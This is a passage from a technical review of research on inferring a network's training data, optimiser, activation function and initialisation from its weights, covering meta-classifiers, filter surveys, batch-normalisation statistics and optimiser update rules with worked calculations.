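The runs differ in length. Eilertsen and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images and measured accuracy on them after each epoch. From the twentieth epoch on, they stopped a run if this accuracy fell five times in a row, dropped below its running average 30 times in total, or stayed unchanged for 30 epochs. They saved each network at 20 points between start and finish, which gives 320,000 snapshots.

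The number of updates per epoch also depends on the dataset. MNIST has 55,000 training images and STL-10 has 5,000, so at the same batch size an epoch on MNIST has eleven times as many updates. Differences between MNIST and STL-10 networks may therefore come partly from the number of updates rather than the images.

On every dataset, the test accuracies form two groups, failed runs and successful runs. Eilertsen and colleagues kept only networks above a threshold between the two: 80% for MNIST, 50% for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and 25% for CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Of the 3,000 networks with the shared architecture, this left 1,758 for fitting the meta-classifiers and 880 for testing them. Of the 13,000 networks with varied architectures, it left 8,035 for fitting and 2,448 for testing.

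The six discrete settings that vary in the smaller collection allow 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 1,920 combinations. The fitting set contains 2,000 randomly drawn networks, so roughly two in three test networks share all six settings with at least one network in it and differ from that network only in learning rate and random start. High test accuracy is therefore good evidence that a footprint survives a new start and a new learning rate, but weaker evidence that it survives an unfamiliar combination of settings. The larger collection provides a stricter test because its 243 architectures raise the number of combinations to 466,560.

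### The 480 features

The arithmetic behind the 480 layer statistics suggests that they leave out the output layer, which has no batch normalisation. The parameter counts support this:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Batch-normalisation values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 600 | 8 | 32 | 640 |
| 2, convolutional | 3,200 | 16 | 64 | 3,280 |
| 3, convolutional | 12,800 | 32 | 128 | 12,960 |
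| 4, fully connected | 65,536 | 128 | 512 | 66,176 |
| 5, fully connected | 8,192 | 64 | 256 | 8,512 |
| Output | 1,280 | 20 | none | 1,300 |

The published totals are 16,880 parameters for the convolutional layers and 75,988 for the fully connected ones. The rows add up to these totals only if the output layer has no normalisation. (It also has 20 units, although every dataset has ten classes.)

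The features use sixteen numbers to summarise the 65,536 weights of layer 4 and another sixteen to summarise the eight biases of layer 1, so they keep almost all the information about those biases but lose much of the detail about the weights. If a classifier relies on bias statistics, this difference may be one reason.

### Accuracy of the meta-classifiers

Eilertsen and colleagues compared the linear support vector machine trained on 480 features with one trained on only 16 features, which were computed over all of a network's parameters together. They also built a *deep meta-classifier*, a convolutional network whose filters slide along a network's 92,868 parameters, arranged in a line. It has 21 layers and almost 11 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as each network it classifies. They trained it on the last four snapshots of each network, a total of 7,032 examples.

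The paper shows the accuracies in a bar chart without printed values and describes them in words. The deep meta-classifier predicted every setting fairly accurately except batch size. The linear classifier on 480 layer statistics came close to it, particularly for the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. Eilertsen and colleagues call this their most surprising result. It also justifies reading the linear classifier's coefficients, which would be uninformative if its predictions were poor. Accuracy was lower with the 16 whole-network statistics.

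The parameter counts explain much of that drop. Layer 4 holds 71 per cent of a network's parameters in its weights, so statistics over the whole network mainly describe that layer. The first layer's filters make up only 0.6 per cent, and the biases of all three convolutional layers together make up 0.06 per cent. Even a clear footprint in these filters or biases may hardly change the whole-network percentiles. An initialisation scheme, however, applies to every filter and weight matrix, so whole-network statistics capture it well.

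The 2024 follow-up supports the point about depth on networks of different architectures. Eilertsen and colleagues split each network's sequence of parameters into 32 equal segments and counted how many values in each segment fell into each of 32 bins between −5 and 5. Linear classifiers on these 1,024 counts clearly outperformed classifiers on the 16 whole-network statistics. However, statistics of this type can miss large differences in accuracy. Two networks trained on MNIST had similar counts, but one reached a test accuracy of 99.0% and the other 19.6%.

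### Where the largest coefficients fell

Eilertsen and colleagues plotted the coefficient norm of every feature by layer and parameter kind. When the classifier predicts the training dataset, the largest norms belong to the 1st and 99th percentiles of the differences between neighbouring filter weights in the first convolutional layer. Their explanation is that these filters pick up edges and other simple patterns directly from the images.

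For the optimiser, the largest norms are for features of the convolutional layers' biases, mostly percentiles of the biases and of their neighbour differences. The paper therefore claims that most of the differences between optimisers are in these biases. The evidence is narrower than this claim, because the 48 features are computed from only 56 biases, and large coefficients show what the classifier used, not how the differences are distributed across all 92,868 parameters. In a preliminary test, deep classifiers lost little accuracy when the biases and normalisation values were removed, so settings must also leave traces in other parameters.

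The activation function affects the running means of the two fully connected layers and, to a lesser degree, the running variances. A short calculation makes this plausible. Each unit's values are batch-normalised before the activation function, so at the start of training they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are normally distributed, the average output is 0.5 for sigmoid, 0.40 for ReLU, 0.16 for ELU and 0 for tanh. Suppose the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer sum to 2. Its values before normalisation then average about 1.0, 0.8, 0.32 or 0, plus the bias, and the running mean stores this average. Across a layer, the running means spread widely under sigmoid and much less under tanh.

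The calculation also shows why a coefficient can point to the wrong layer. The running mean of layer 5 reflects the activation function applied to the output of layer 4. This causes no error here because all hidden layers of a network use the same function. If a researcher had changed the function in layer 4 alone, the large coefficient would probably have appeared at layer 5 instead.

For initialisation, no layer or parameter kind has especially large coefficients, even though initialisation is among the easiest settings to recognise. This is probably because the penalty on squared coefficients spreads the classifier's weight over statistics that carry the same information. The initialisation scheme affects the filters and weight matrices of all five layers, so each gets a modest share. A coefficient plot therefore makes an effect concentrated in one part of the network look more important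 than one spread across all of it.

### Classifiers that see only 5,000 parameters

A second set of experiments does not depend on coefficients. Eilertsen and colleagues fitted deep meta-classifiers on the larger collection, but gave them only 5,000 consecutive parameters from a random position in each network, about 5 per cent of the average network. If such a classifier recognises a setting, that stretch of parameters must contain information about it. They fitted separate classifiers on stretches from anywhere in the network, from the convolutional layers only and from the fully connected layers only.

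These deep classifiers did very well given how little input they had. Linear classifiers on 16 statistics of the same stretches did poorly, because a random stretch can come from any layer and the statistics of different layers are not comparable. Nonlinear support vector machines did better but were still mostly far behind the deep classifiers. The dataset was easier to recognise from the convolutional layers than from the fully connected ones. This fits the coefficient reading, and it comes from a different method and different networks.

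The classifiers could predict filter size to some extent from fully connected weights alone, even though it is a property of the convolutional layers. This is the most instructive result because it confirms the concern that a footprint in one layer may come from a change in another.

Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the length of the stretch from 100 to 20,000 parameters. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length, and more steeply for the activation function than for the dataset. They infer that the activation function is a more global property of the weights. But the same steep rise would appear if most of the information were concentrated in a few places, such as the running means, because a longer stretch is more likely to include them.

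### Maps over depth and training time

Eilertsen and colleagues applied one classifier at many positions in the networks and to all 20 snapshots, then mapped its accuracy by network depth and training progress. Accuracy in predicting the optimiser is about the same at all depths except for a high peak near the first layers. They see rough agreement between this pattern and the large coefficients of the convolutional biases.

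The agreement is rough. In the shared architecture, the first 5,000 parameters cover the first two layers and part of the third layer's filters. They include 24 biases among thousands of filter weights, so it is impossible to tell from the peak which of these identify the optimiser. Maps from classifiers restricted to convolutional or to fully connected layers are more specific. They show stripes of higher accuracy, which most likely mark the positions of biases for the optimiser and of running means for the activation function.

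The map for initialisation shows how quickly training erases the starting point. Accuracy declines in every layer as training goes on, and fastest in the convolutional layers and the last one or two fully connected layers. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the layers nearest the images and nearest the labels move away from their starting values sooner than those in between. They suggest this could be a reason to give the last layers their own learning rate. Even at its lowest, the accuracy for initialisation is still high. The maps for other settings are harder to interpret early in training, because the classifiers learned only from the last two snapshots of each run. Low accuracy on an early snapshot may mean that the footprint has not formed yet, or that it looks different from its final form.

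Overall, initialisation was the easiest setting to recognise from short stretches of weights, followed by the activation function and the optimiser, and then the dataset. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that optimisation techniques can affect weights more strongly than training data do. That conclusion depends heavily on which options were tested. Constant weights of 0.1 and random weights with a standard deviation of 1 are very different starting points, while all five datasets are small collections of images in ten classes. The order might well be different if the only initialisations were the two Glorot schemes and the datasets included, for example, medical scans.

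### Predicting accuracy, and a collection built by volunteers

Unterthiner and colleagues also predicted accuracy that year. They trained every network for exactly 86 epochs, so run length did not vary as it did in the other study, and they kept the failed runs. Their decision trees, using layer statistics, reached an $R^2$ between 0.984 (on CIFAR-10) and 0.993 across four datasets.

Unterthiner and colleagues also gave the predictor the raw parameters of one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.959 with the first convolutional layer, 0.926 with the second, 0.928 with the third and 0.969 with the output layer, compared with 0.970 with all of them. This test directly measures how much each layer reveals, and the scores are close. When so many layers carry nearly the same information, a method that ranks them has little basis for placing one above another. That may be why the researchers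 found no clear and consistent signal in the trees' importance scores or with two other methods of selecting features.

Unterthiner and colleagues found by visual inspection that, in the first and last layers, the distance between the largest and smallest bias often rises with accuracy. When the CIFAR-10 networks are plotted by these two distances, most of those trained with plain gradient descent fall along a line, while those trained with Adam or RMSProp form two separate groups, one successful and one near chance. The largest bias in the output layer separates these two groups perfectly, since it is above 0.1 in the successful networks and below 0.1 in the failed ones. So biases stood out in connection with optimisers here too, although the networks had no batch normalisation and no linear classifier was involved. They offer the pattern as a source of hypotheses and claim no special significance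 for it.

A predictor fitted on one dataset also ranked networks trained on another, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.60 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is expected from random ordering. On much larger networks of a different design, predictors using only the last layer's statistics ranked test accuracy less well, with a $\tau$ of 0.28 to 0.59.

Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, studied training data by themselves. More than 2,200 volunteers lent their home computers to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to imitate simple machines that turn input signals into output signals. Within each part of the collection, all networks have the same shape and only the imitated machine changes, so there are no other deliberate differences to confuse matters. The classifiers used the raw weights, with 1,000 networks per class:

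| Task | Chance | Decision tree | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 5 machines | 20% | 87% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Which of 100 machines | 1% | 3% | 5% | 23% | 46% |

Naive Bayes succeeded even though it treats each weight separately and the arbitrary order of units makes such comparisons between networks unreliable. It can still detect that weights in a certain region tend to be larger or more spread out for one machine than for another. A layer's mean and variance contain this kind of information, which was nearly enough to distinguish five machines but not a hundred similar ones.

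Clemens also trained networks on altered machines that invert their output after a secret input sequence. Naive Bayes distinguished these networks from normal ones with 99 or 100% accuracy for three of the five machines, but only 61% and 55% for the other two (chance is 50%). Training ended when the error fell below a fixed limit, so harder tasks took longer to train. Some differences between classes may therefore reflect training time rather than what the networks learned.

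### Learned descriptions of weights

Later work mostly stopped using hand-designed statistics. According to Han and colleagues, researchers first built encoders that ignore the order of units by design, and then models that generate new weights. In an early step, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Neural Network Weights for Model Characteristic Prediction*, trained an encoder to learn descriptions of networks from their weights. The encoder compressed the weights so that a decoder could restore them, and it learned to give similar descriptions to reordered copies of the same network. A linear model then predicted the network's characteristics from its description.

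Accuracy from raw weights can depend heavily on whether the networks share a random seed. In a collection of MNIST networks that all used the same seed, a linear classifier recognised the initialisation scheme from raw weights with 87.7% accuracy. When each network had its own seed, accuracy fell to 38.3%, presumably because the classifier had relied on recognising particular starting numbers. With layer statistics, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 56.1%, which was still higher than the learned description's 48.2% with varied seeds. The learned description was much better at predicting test accuracy in the same varied-seed collection, with an $R^2$ of 0.857 against 0.601 for layer statistics.

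For example, in *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) used networks trained on 20 image datasets. They identified a network's dataset with 77% accuracy by comparing a learned description of the network with its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose to 98% when they also trained the encoder to match each network's description to a description of its dataset, though this gives the encoder the information it is tested on.

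Learned descriptions are more accurate, but they make it harder to locate an effect. One number in a description may combine weights from many layers, so a large coefficient on it cannot be traced to a layer or a kind of parameter. Asefaw and colleagues keep a separate description for each slice of the weights, and they found the dataset signal evenly distributed over the slices. This may not contradict the 2020 reading, which places the signal in the first layer's filters, because their encoder processes many slices together and the description of a late slice may contain information from an early one.

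## How training data show in filters and normalisation statistics

According to the 2020 coefficients, the dataset's effect appears in the first layer's filters. The training rule gives a reason to expect this, because only the first layer multiplies its weights by pixels, while later layers work on numbers that earlier layers have already filtered and normalised.

### Filter updates as sums of image patches

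Take one filter in the first layer, with weights $w$, and let $x_p$ be the image patch under it at position $p$. For a five-by-five filter on a colour image, both are lists of 75 numbers. Before normalisation, the filter's output is $z_p = w\cdot x_p + b$. The loss $L$ depends on $w$ only through these outputs, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_p \delta_p\,x_p, \qquad \delta_p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_p},$$

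where the sum runs over all positions in all images of the batch. The error signal $\delta_p$ measures how fast the loss would rise if the output at $p$ rose. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta\sum_p\delta_p x_p$, which is a weighted sum of patches. A trained filter is therefore its random start plus a long weighted sum of pieces of the training images. (Momentum preserves this. Adam and RMSProp rescale the step of each weight separately, which distorts the sum.)

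For two neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$, the difference between their weights changes by

$$-\eta\sum_p \delta_p\,(x_{p,j}-x_{p,i}).$$

A patch whose two pixels are equally bright does not change the difference between the two filter weights. Suppose a batch has three patches of two pixels each: a dark one (0.1, 0.1), a bright one (0.9, 0.9) and an edge (0.1, 0.9), with error signals 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The gradient, summed over the patches, is (0.24, −0.16). With a learning rate of 0.1, the left weight falls by 0.024 and the right one rises by 0.016. The difference between them changes by 0.04, all of it from the edge. This links edges in the images to the neighbour differences that got the largest coefficients for the dataset.

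Batch normalisation stops the overall brightness and contrast of the images from affecting these updates. Making every patch brighter by the same amount shifts all of a filter's outputs equally, and doubling the contrast of every image doubles the spread of those outputs. Normalisation cancels both changes, so the loss and its gradient stay the same, apart from small effects at the image borders. The filters in the 2020 networks can therefore reflect which pixels vary together and how common edges are, but not a dataset's overall brightness or contrast.

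The same formula holds in a deeper layer, with the previous layer's outputs in place of the pixels, so the data affect that layer only in the form that earlier layers pass on. Even first-layer filters reflect more than the images, because the error signals in the first layer depend on the labels and on every later layer.

Training images shape a network's filters even when the labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, compared the covariance of pixels across CIFAR-10 image patches with the covariance of weights across the first-layer filters of networks trained on those images. The main directions of variation nearly agreed throughout training, with both real and random labels. The researchers also proved that these directions agree for normally distributed inputs with random labels.

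Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, proposed a rule that includes the task. If the rows of $W$ are the filters of a layer and $g_p$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to patch $p$, then after training

$$W^{\top}W \;\propto\; \sum_p g_p\,g_p^{\top}.$$

Filters amplify the pixels of a patch that most change the network's output. The correlation between this amplification and the output's sensitivity to the pixels was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof covers only one step of gradient descent from zero weights, so the support for fully trained networks is empirical.

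Beaglehole and colleagues also obtained edge detectors from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, without using a neural network. Those detectors worked on ImageNet photographs too. Finding edge detectors in a first layer is therefore weak evidence of which images the network learned from. A classifier has to rely on finer differences, such as how strong the detectors are.

### Grey images in three colour channels

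One such difference may have nothing to do with what the images show. In the grey MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images that Eilertsen and colleagues copied into three colour channels, the three values at each pixel are equal, so the three weights that multiply them receive equal gradients. If $w^{R}$ and $w^{G}$ are the red and green weights at one pixel, then after any number of steps $t$

$$w^{R}_t - w^{G}_t = w^{R}_0 - w^{G}_0 .$$

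This also holds for Adam and RMSProp, because equal gradient histories lead to equal steps. If the three weights start at 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02 and training adds 0.30 to each, they end at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.32, and the gaps between them stay the same. Training on colour photographs might instead change the weights by 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20, which would change the gaps.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) use the general version of this fact in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, which studies two-layer networks where only the first layer is trained. If all inputs lie in a subspace, training never changes the part of each first-layer weight vector perpendicular to it. Grey patches occupy at most 25 of the 75 dimensions, so a first-layer filter keeps its random initial weights in the other 50. These weights have no effect on grey images, but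 Melamed and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a small change to the input in the unused directions can change the predicted class. A penalty on large weights shrinks these leftover weights. The 2020 networks instead used dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not shrink weights.

A meta-classifier could therefore recognise grey networks without recognising digits or clothes. Depending on the storage order, up to 50 of the 74 differences between neighbouring weights in a filter would keep their initial values in these networks. If the five datasets were equally common, a classifier that could only tell grey from colour, and guessed within each group, would be right for 40 per cent of networks, twice the rate of random guessing.

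This is an inference from the training rule, and Eilertsen and colleagues did not test it. The signal would also depend on initialisation and image noise. With constant initialisation, all the colour differences in a grey network stay at exactly zero, which is easy to detect. With random normal initialisation, they have a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with about 0.12 under the Glorot schemes, and this wider spread could hide the effect of colour images. The distorted training images include random noise, and if the noise differs between channels, the equality is only approximate. Converting all five datasets to grey and refitting the classifier would show how much of its accuracy depends on colour format.

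Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, came close to such a test. Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of a small image classifier as text, with no tools, and asked which dataset it had learned from. Two of the classifiers had trained on KMNIST, a set of grey images of Japanese characters, copied into three channels. Although the prompt described the input as colour, Claude ruled out colour datasets in both cases, by the argument above. In these networks each first-layer weight starts between −0.192 and 0.192, so two weights with identical updates cannot differ by more than 0.385. The largest gaps were 0.367 and 0.345. Claude recognised handwriting-like strokes on a dark background but named the wrong dataset, MNIST.

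A gap above the limit of 0.385 rules out grey training images, but a smaller gap can also mean that training barely moved the weights. Two networks that Ahmed trained on colour photographs of fast food had largest gaps of 0.383 and 0.382. They had learned from only 2,400 images, and in one of them 95.8 per cent of the first-layer weights were still within their initial range.

Resizing the training images can also affect a network's filters and statistics. Eilertsen and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images from 28 to 32 pixels and shrank the STL-10 photographs from 96 to 32, while the CIFAR-10 photographs were already 32. Resizing changes how similar neighbouring pixels are, so even a difference between CIFAR-10 and STL-10 networks might be partly due to it.

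### Surveys of trained filters

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted that networks trained on natural images tend to develop similar first layers, with blobs of colour and Gabor filters (striped patterns that respond to edges of one orientation). The more universal these patterns are, the less we can learn from them about a particular dataset.

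In the largest survey, *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 three-by-three filters from 647 networks, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task. They divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its pattern mattered, and described it by nine coefficients on a common set of basic patterns. They measured how much the distributions of these coefficients differed between groups of networks.

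The differences between visual categories, such as natural scenes and seismic images, were mostly small. Medical images stood out, but mainly because their networks contained many layers of near-zero or repetitive filters. The networks in the handwriting group were all far too large for their task and had the same defect. In a collection of published networks like this one, dataset and network size vary together, so a difference between categories may be due to size. The 2020 collection avoids this problem through its random draws.

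Classification networks differed most from one another in the first and last tenths of their depth. This is loosely consistent with training data leaving a trace in the first layer, but 355 of the 647 networks were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, so much of the variation must have other causes.

Small average differences in the survey are compatible with an accurate meta-classifier, because a classifier can use a small shift if it is consistent. The rescaling also removed all information about the size of the weights, which the variance and the percentiles contain. Gavrikov and Keuper treated the red, green and blue parts of a first-layer filter as three separate filters, so their method cannot detect the colour differences that grey images leave unchanged.

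In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with all images at 32 by 32 pixels, and found nearly the same basic spatial patterns each time. Training on ImageNet with random labels produced a slightly distorted version of the same set. They then fixed the spatial patterns and compared the weights each layer uses to combine the previous layer's channels. These weights were similar across datasets in the early layers and became less similar with depth. By this measure, the dataset-specific part of a network is near the output, which is the opposite of what the 2020 coefficients suggest.

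Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Guth and Ménard compared mainly the directions in which weights vary, while the 2020 layer statistics also depend on how large the weights are. Their datasets all contain colour photographs, while two of the five datasets used in 2020 contain grey images. Refitting the 2020 classifier on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 alone would distinguish between these explanations. If the first layer's filters no longer had large coefficients, the grey images would be the likely cause of the conflict.

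Recent work adds evidence for universal filters in networks that filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues moved filters from networks trained on one dataset into networks for another and kept them frozen. The networks still performed well, even with filters from deep layers. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the same group reported that most of the thousands of filters in such networks have the form $af+b$, where $f$ is one of eight patterns and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. They found the eight patterns by compressing seven-by-seven filters to a single number each, generating candidate filters from a range of such numbers, and searching for a minimal set that could replace a trained network's own filters (*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 2025).

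Even if every network used the same eight patterns, layer statistics could still differ between datasets, because the dataset could affect the scales, the offsets and how often each pattern occurs. In the filter $af+b$, the variance of the weights is $a^2$ times the variance of $f$, and their mean shifts with $b$. None of these studies tested whether the dataset has these effects.

### Running means and variances as moving averages

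Overall brightness and contrast, which normalisation keeps out of the filter updates, reappear in the normalisation statistics. During training, each batch with mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ updates the running mean $m$ and running variance $v$ by

$$m \leftarrow \rho\,m + (1-\rho)\,\mu_B, \qquad v \leftarrow \rho\,v + (1-\rho)\,\sigma_B^2,$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed number such as 0.9. With $m$ starting at 0 and three batches with means 2.0, 2.4 and 1.9, the running mean goes to 0.20, then 0.42, then 0.57. It needs 44 batches to come within one per cent of a constant batch mean. From then on it forgets quickly: with $\rho = 0.9$, the last 22 batches carry 90 per cent of the weight. A running mean therefore describes the data as they pass through the network at the very end of training.

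The running variance usually starts at 1. If each update keeps 0.9 of the old value, $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value remains after three updates, and the stored value is close to 0.729 when the batch variances are small. Claude used this in Ahmed's experiment to infer, correctly, that some networks had trained for only about three steps. In very short runs, then, these statistics mainly reflect the length of the run.

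In the first layer, the long-run values have a simple form. If $\bar x$ is the average patch of the training images and $\Sigma$ the covariance table of the patches, then for a filter $w$

$$m \approx w\cdot\bar x + b, \qquad v \approx w^{\top}\Sigma\,w .$$

On dark images with an average brightness of 0.1, a filter whose 75 weights all equal 0.01 has a running mean of 0.075 plus the bias. On photographs with an average brightness of 0.5, its running mean is 0.375 plus the bias. For an edge filter whose weights sum to zero, the running mean is close to the bias for both sets of images, but the running variance is larger where the images have more or stronger edges. A running statistic therefore depends on both the data and the filter, and we need to know one to recover the other.

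Claude had both filters and normalisation statistics in the KMNIST networks. It used the statistics to infer sparse strokes on a dark background and to estimate the background value at −0.41 (the true value was −0.47). This estimate contributed to the wrong answer. The background value is usually −0.42 for MNIST and −0.55 for KMNIST, but Ahmed had padded the images with black borders before computing the average, which moved the KMNIST value towards that of MNIST.

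### Two causes of the same running mean

In later layers, running means depend on the activation function of the layer before, which is how the 2020 classifier could recognise it. They also depend on the data. Normalisation fixes the mean and spread of the values that enter the activation function, but not the shape of their distribution. The table gives the average output for three distributions that all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

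| Values entering the activation function | Sigmoid | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Half −1, half 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nine in ten −1/3, one in ten 3 | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.19 |

The last row resembles a unit that detects something rare. Tanh outputs centre on zero only if the distribution is symmetric. Under ReLU, a change in the data alone can move the average from 0.30 to 0.50, which is more than the average changes when sigmoid replaces ReLU on normally distributed values. If a unit in the next layer has zero bias and incoming weights that sum to 2, a running mean of 1.0 may come from sigmoid on the first distribution or from ReLU on the second.

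The random draws of 2020 average out the effect of the data, but a researcher with a single network, or with a collection whose settings are correlated, cannot tell from the running mean alone whether the activation function or the data produced it. The learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ complicate this further because they also change the activation function's input.

### Normalisation statistics and the domain of the data

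The clearest evidence that data shape these statistics comes from an experiment with fixed weights. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) fed a single ImageNet-trained network batches of 64 images from either Caltech-256 or Bing image search results, with the same classes in both sources. For each batch, they listed the mean and variance of every unit in one layer. A linear support vector machine could identify a batch's source from this list almost perfectly. Plots of the lists showed separate clusters for the two sources in both a shallow and a deep layer.

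Like the 2020 design, this one uses a linear classifier on layer statistics, but each data point is a batch of images instead of a network. Since nothing else changed, the data must have caused the difference. The deep layer also separated the sources, which is evidence against tying the dataset to the first layer alone.

Li and colleagues then hypothesised that a network's weights store information about the labels, while its normalisation statistics store information about the *domain*, meaning the source and style of the images. If so, replacing the statistics should adapt a network to a new domain. Their method, adaptive batch normalisation, recomputes every mean and variance on images from the new domain, which need no labels, and leaves all the weights unchanged.

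| Test | Original statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Office objects, average of six pairs of domains (accuracy) | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Office, from product photos to webcam (accuracy) | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Office, from webcam to product photos (accuracy) | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Bing to Caltech-256 (accuracy) | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Caltech-256 to Bing (accuracy) | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Clouds, from satellite GF2 to GF1 (overlap with true areas) | 39.0% | 64.5% |
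| Clouds, from satellite GF2 to Tianhui (overlap with true areas) | 14.5% | 29.7% |

The gains are large for the satellites, whose sensors differ in colour and in the range of values they produce. Means and variances can express those differences. For ordinary photographs the gains are modest, and in one direction accuracy fell slightly. If the statistics held everything specific to a domain, as hypothesised, replacing them should have helped much more, so part of what ties a network to its training images must be in the weights. Later methods went beyond replacing the statistics. The survey *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) describes domain-specific batch normalisation, in which a network has a separate normalisation branch for each domain.

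## How the optimiser shows in biases, weight sizes and singular values

The training data shape the gradient, and the optimiser uses the gradient to update the parameters. Optimisers differ mainly in how the size of a step depends on the size of the gradient. This difference can be visible even in parameters that have no effect on a network's output.

### Three update rules

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one parameter $\theta$ at step $t$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Momentum SGD (stochastic gradient descent with momentum) adds up past gradients, with older ones fading, and moves against the sum. With the momentum of 0.95 that Eilertsen and colleagues used, the rule is

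$$u_t = 0.95\,u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,u_t .$$

Each gradient eventually moves the parameter by $20\,\eta g_t$, because $1/(1-0.95) = 20$.

RMSProp divides the gradient by its own recent size, which it estimates from a running average of squares. The 2020 networks used the default version in Google's software library TensorFlow. In the form given in TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.ApplyRMSProp*, with the 2020 constants, it is

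$$v_t = 0.9\,v_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t+10^{-10}}} .$$

Adam averages both the gradient and its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8}.$$

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero: $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-0.9^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-0.999^t)$.

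Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.0001, and the learning rate is 0.001. Momentum SGD settles at steps of 0.002 for the first and 0.000002 for the second. Adam and RMSProp move both by about 0.001 per step, because they keep the gradient's sign but remove its size almost completely.

This holds for a gradient whose size stays constant. *Why Adam Works Better with β1=β2* (2026) shows that Adam's step is independent of the gradient's scale, to first order, only if its two averages decay at the same rate, which they don't with β1=0.9 and β2=0.999. If a gradient suddenly shrinks tenfold, the average in the numerator adapts within a few dozen steps, but the one in the denominator takes thousands, and in the meantime the parameter moves more slowly.

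### A bias with a gradient of zero

Because batch normalisation cancels the convolutional biases of the 2020 networks, the loss does not depend on them, and the exact gradient of each bias is zero. In the notation of the previous section, this gradient is the sum of the error signals,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_p \delta_p = 0 .$$

For example, take again the unit with the values 1, 1, 3, 3 and the normalised values $y = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$. Let $h_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the $i$-th normalised value, and suppose $h = (0.4,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ -0.2)$. The chain rule gives

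$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\left(h_i - \bar h - y_i\,\overline{hy}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Here $\sigma_B = 1$, $\bar h = 0.1$ and $\overline{hy} = -0.1$, so the error signals are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. They sum to zero, and they would do so for any other $h$.

A 32-bit number holds about seven digits, so the computed sum usually differs from zero by a tiny remainder $r$. In the PyTorch forum thread *Use of BatchNorm1d seems to prevent some model parameters from being updated*, two biases in front of batch normalisation had gradients of 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ and −1.79 × 10⁻⁷. These are 1 and −3 times $2^{-24}$, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1, as one would expect from rounding.

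The reply in that thread concludes that the bias does not change. For plain gradient descent this is true for all practical purposes. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 6 × 10⁻⁸ moves the bias by 6 × 10⁻¹¹. But Adam divides the remainder by its own size. If $r$ stays about equally large from step to step, each remainder moves the bias by about

$$\eta\,\frac{r}{r+\epsilon} .$$

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* gives the same fraction for training on the full training set in the limit of small steps. In that limit, Adam and RMSProp both move each parameter by its gradient divided by the gradient's absolute value plus $\epsilon$.

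With $\eta = 0.001$, $r = 10^{-7}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a step is 0.00091, which is 91 per cent of the largest step a steady gradient can produce. If the sign of the remainder is random, a parameter is typically $\sqrt N$ steps from its starting point after $N$ steps of equal size, so after 10,000 steps the bias has drifted by about 100 × 0.00091 = 0.09. Averaging the gradients spreads the effect of each one over several steps but hardly changes the total. Under plain SGD the drift is 100 × 0.001 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸, and with a momentum of 0.95 it is twenty times that, 2 × 10⁻⁷.

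RMSProp is in between because TensorFlow adds its constant, 10⁻¹⁰, inside the square root, so the denominator is never below 10⁻⁵. A remainder of 10⁻⁷ then gives steps of 0.00001 and a drift of 0.001.

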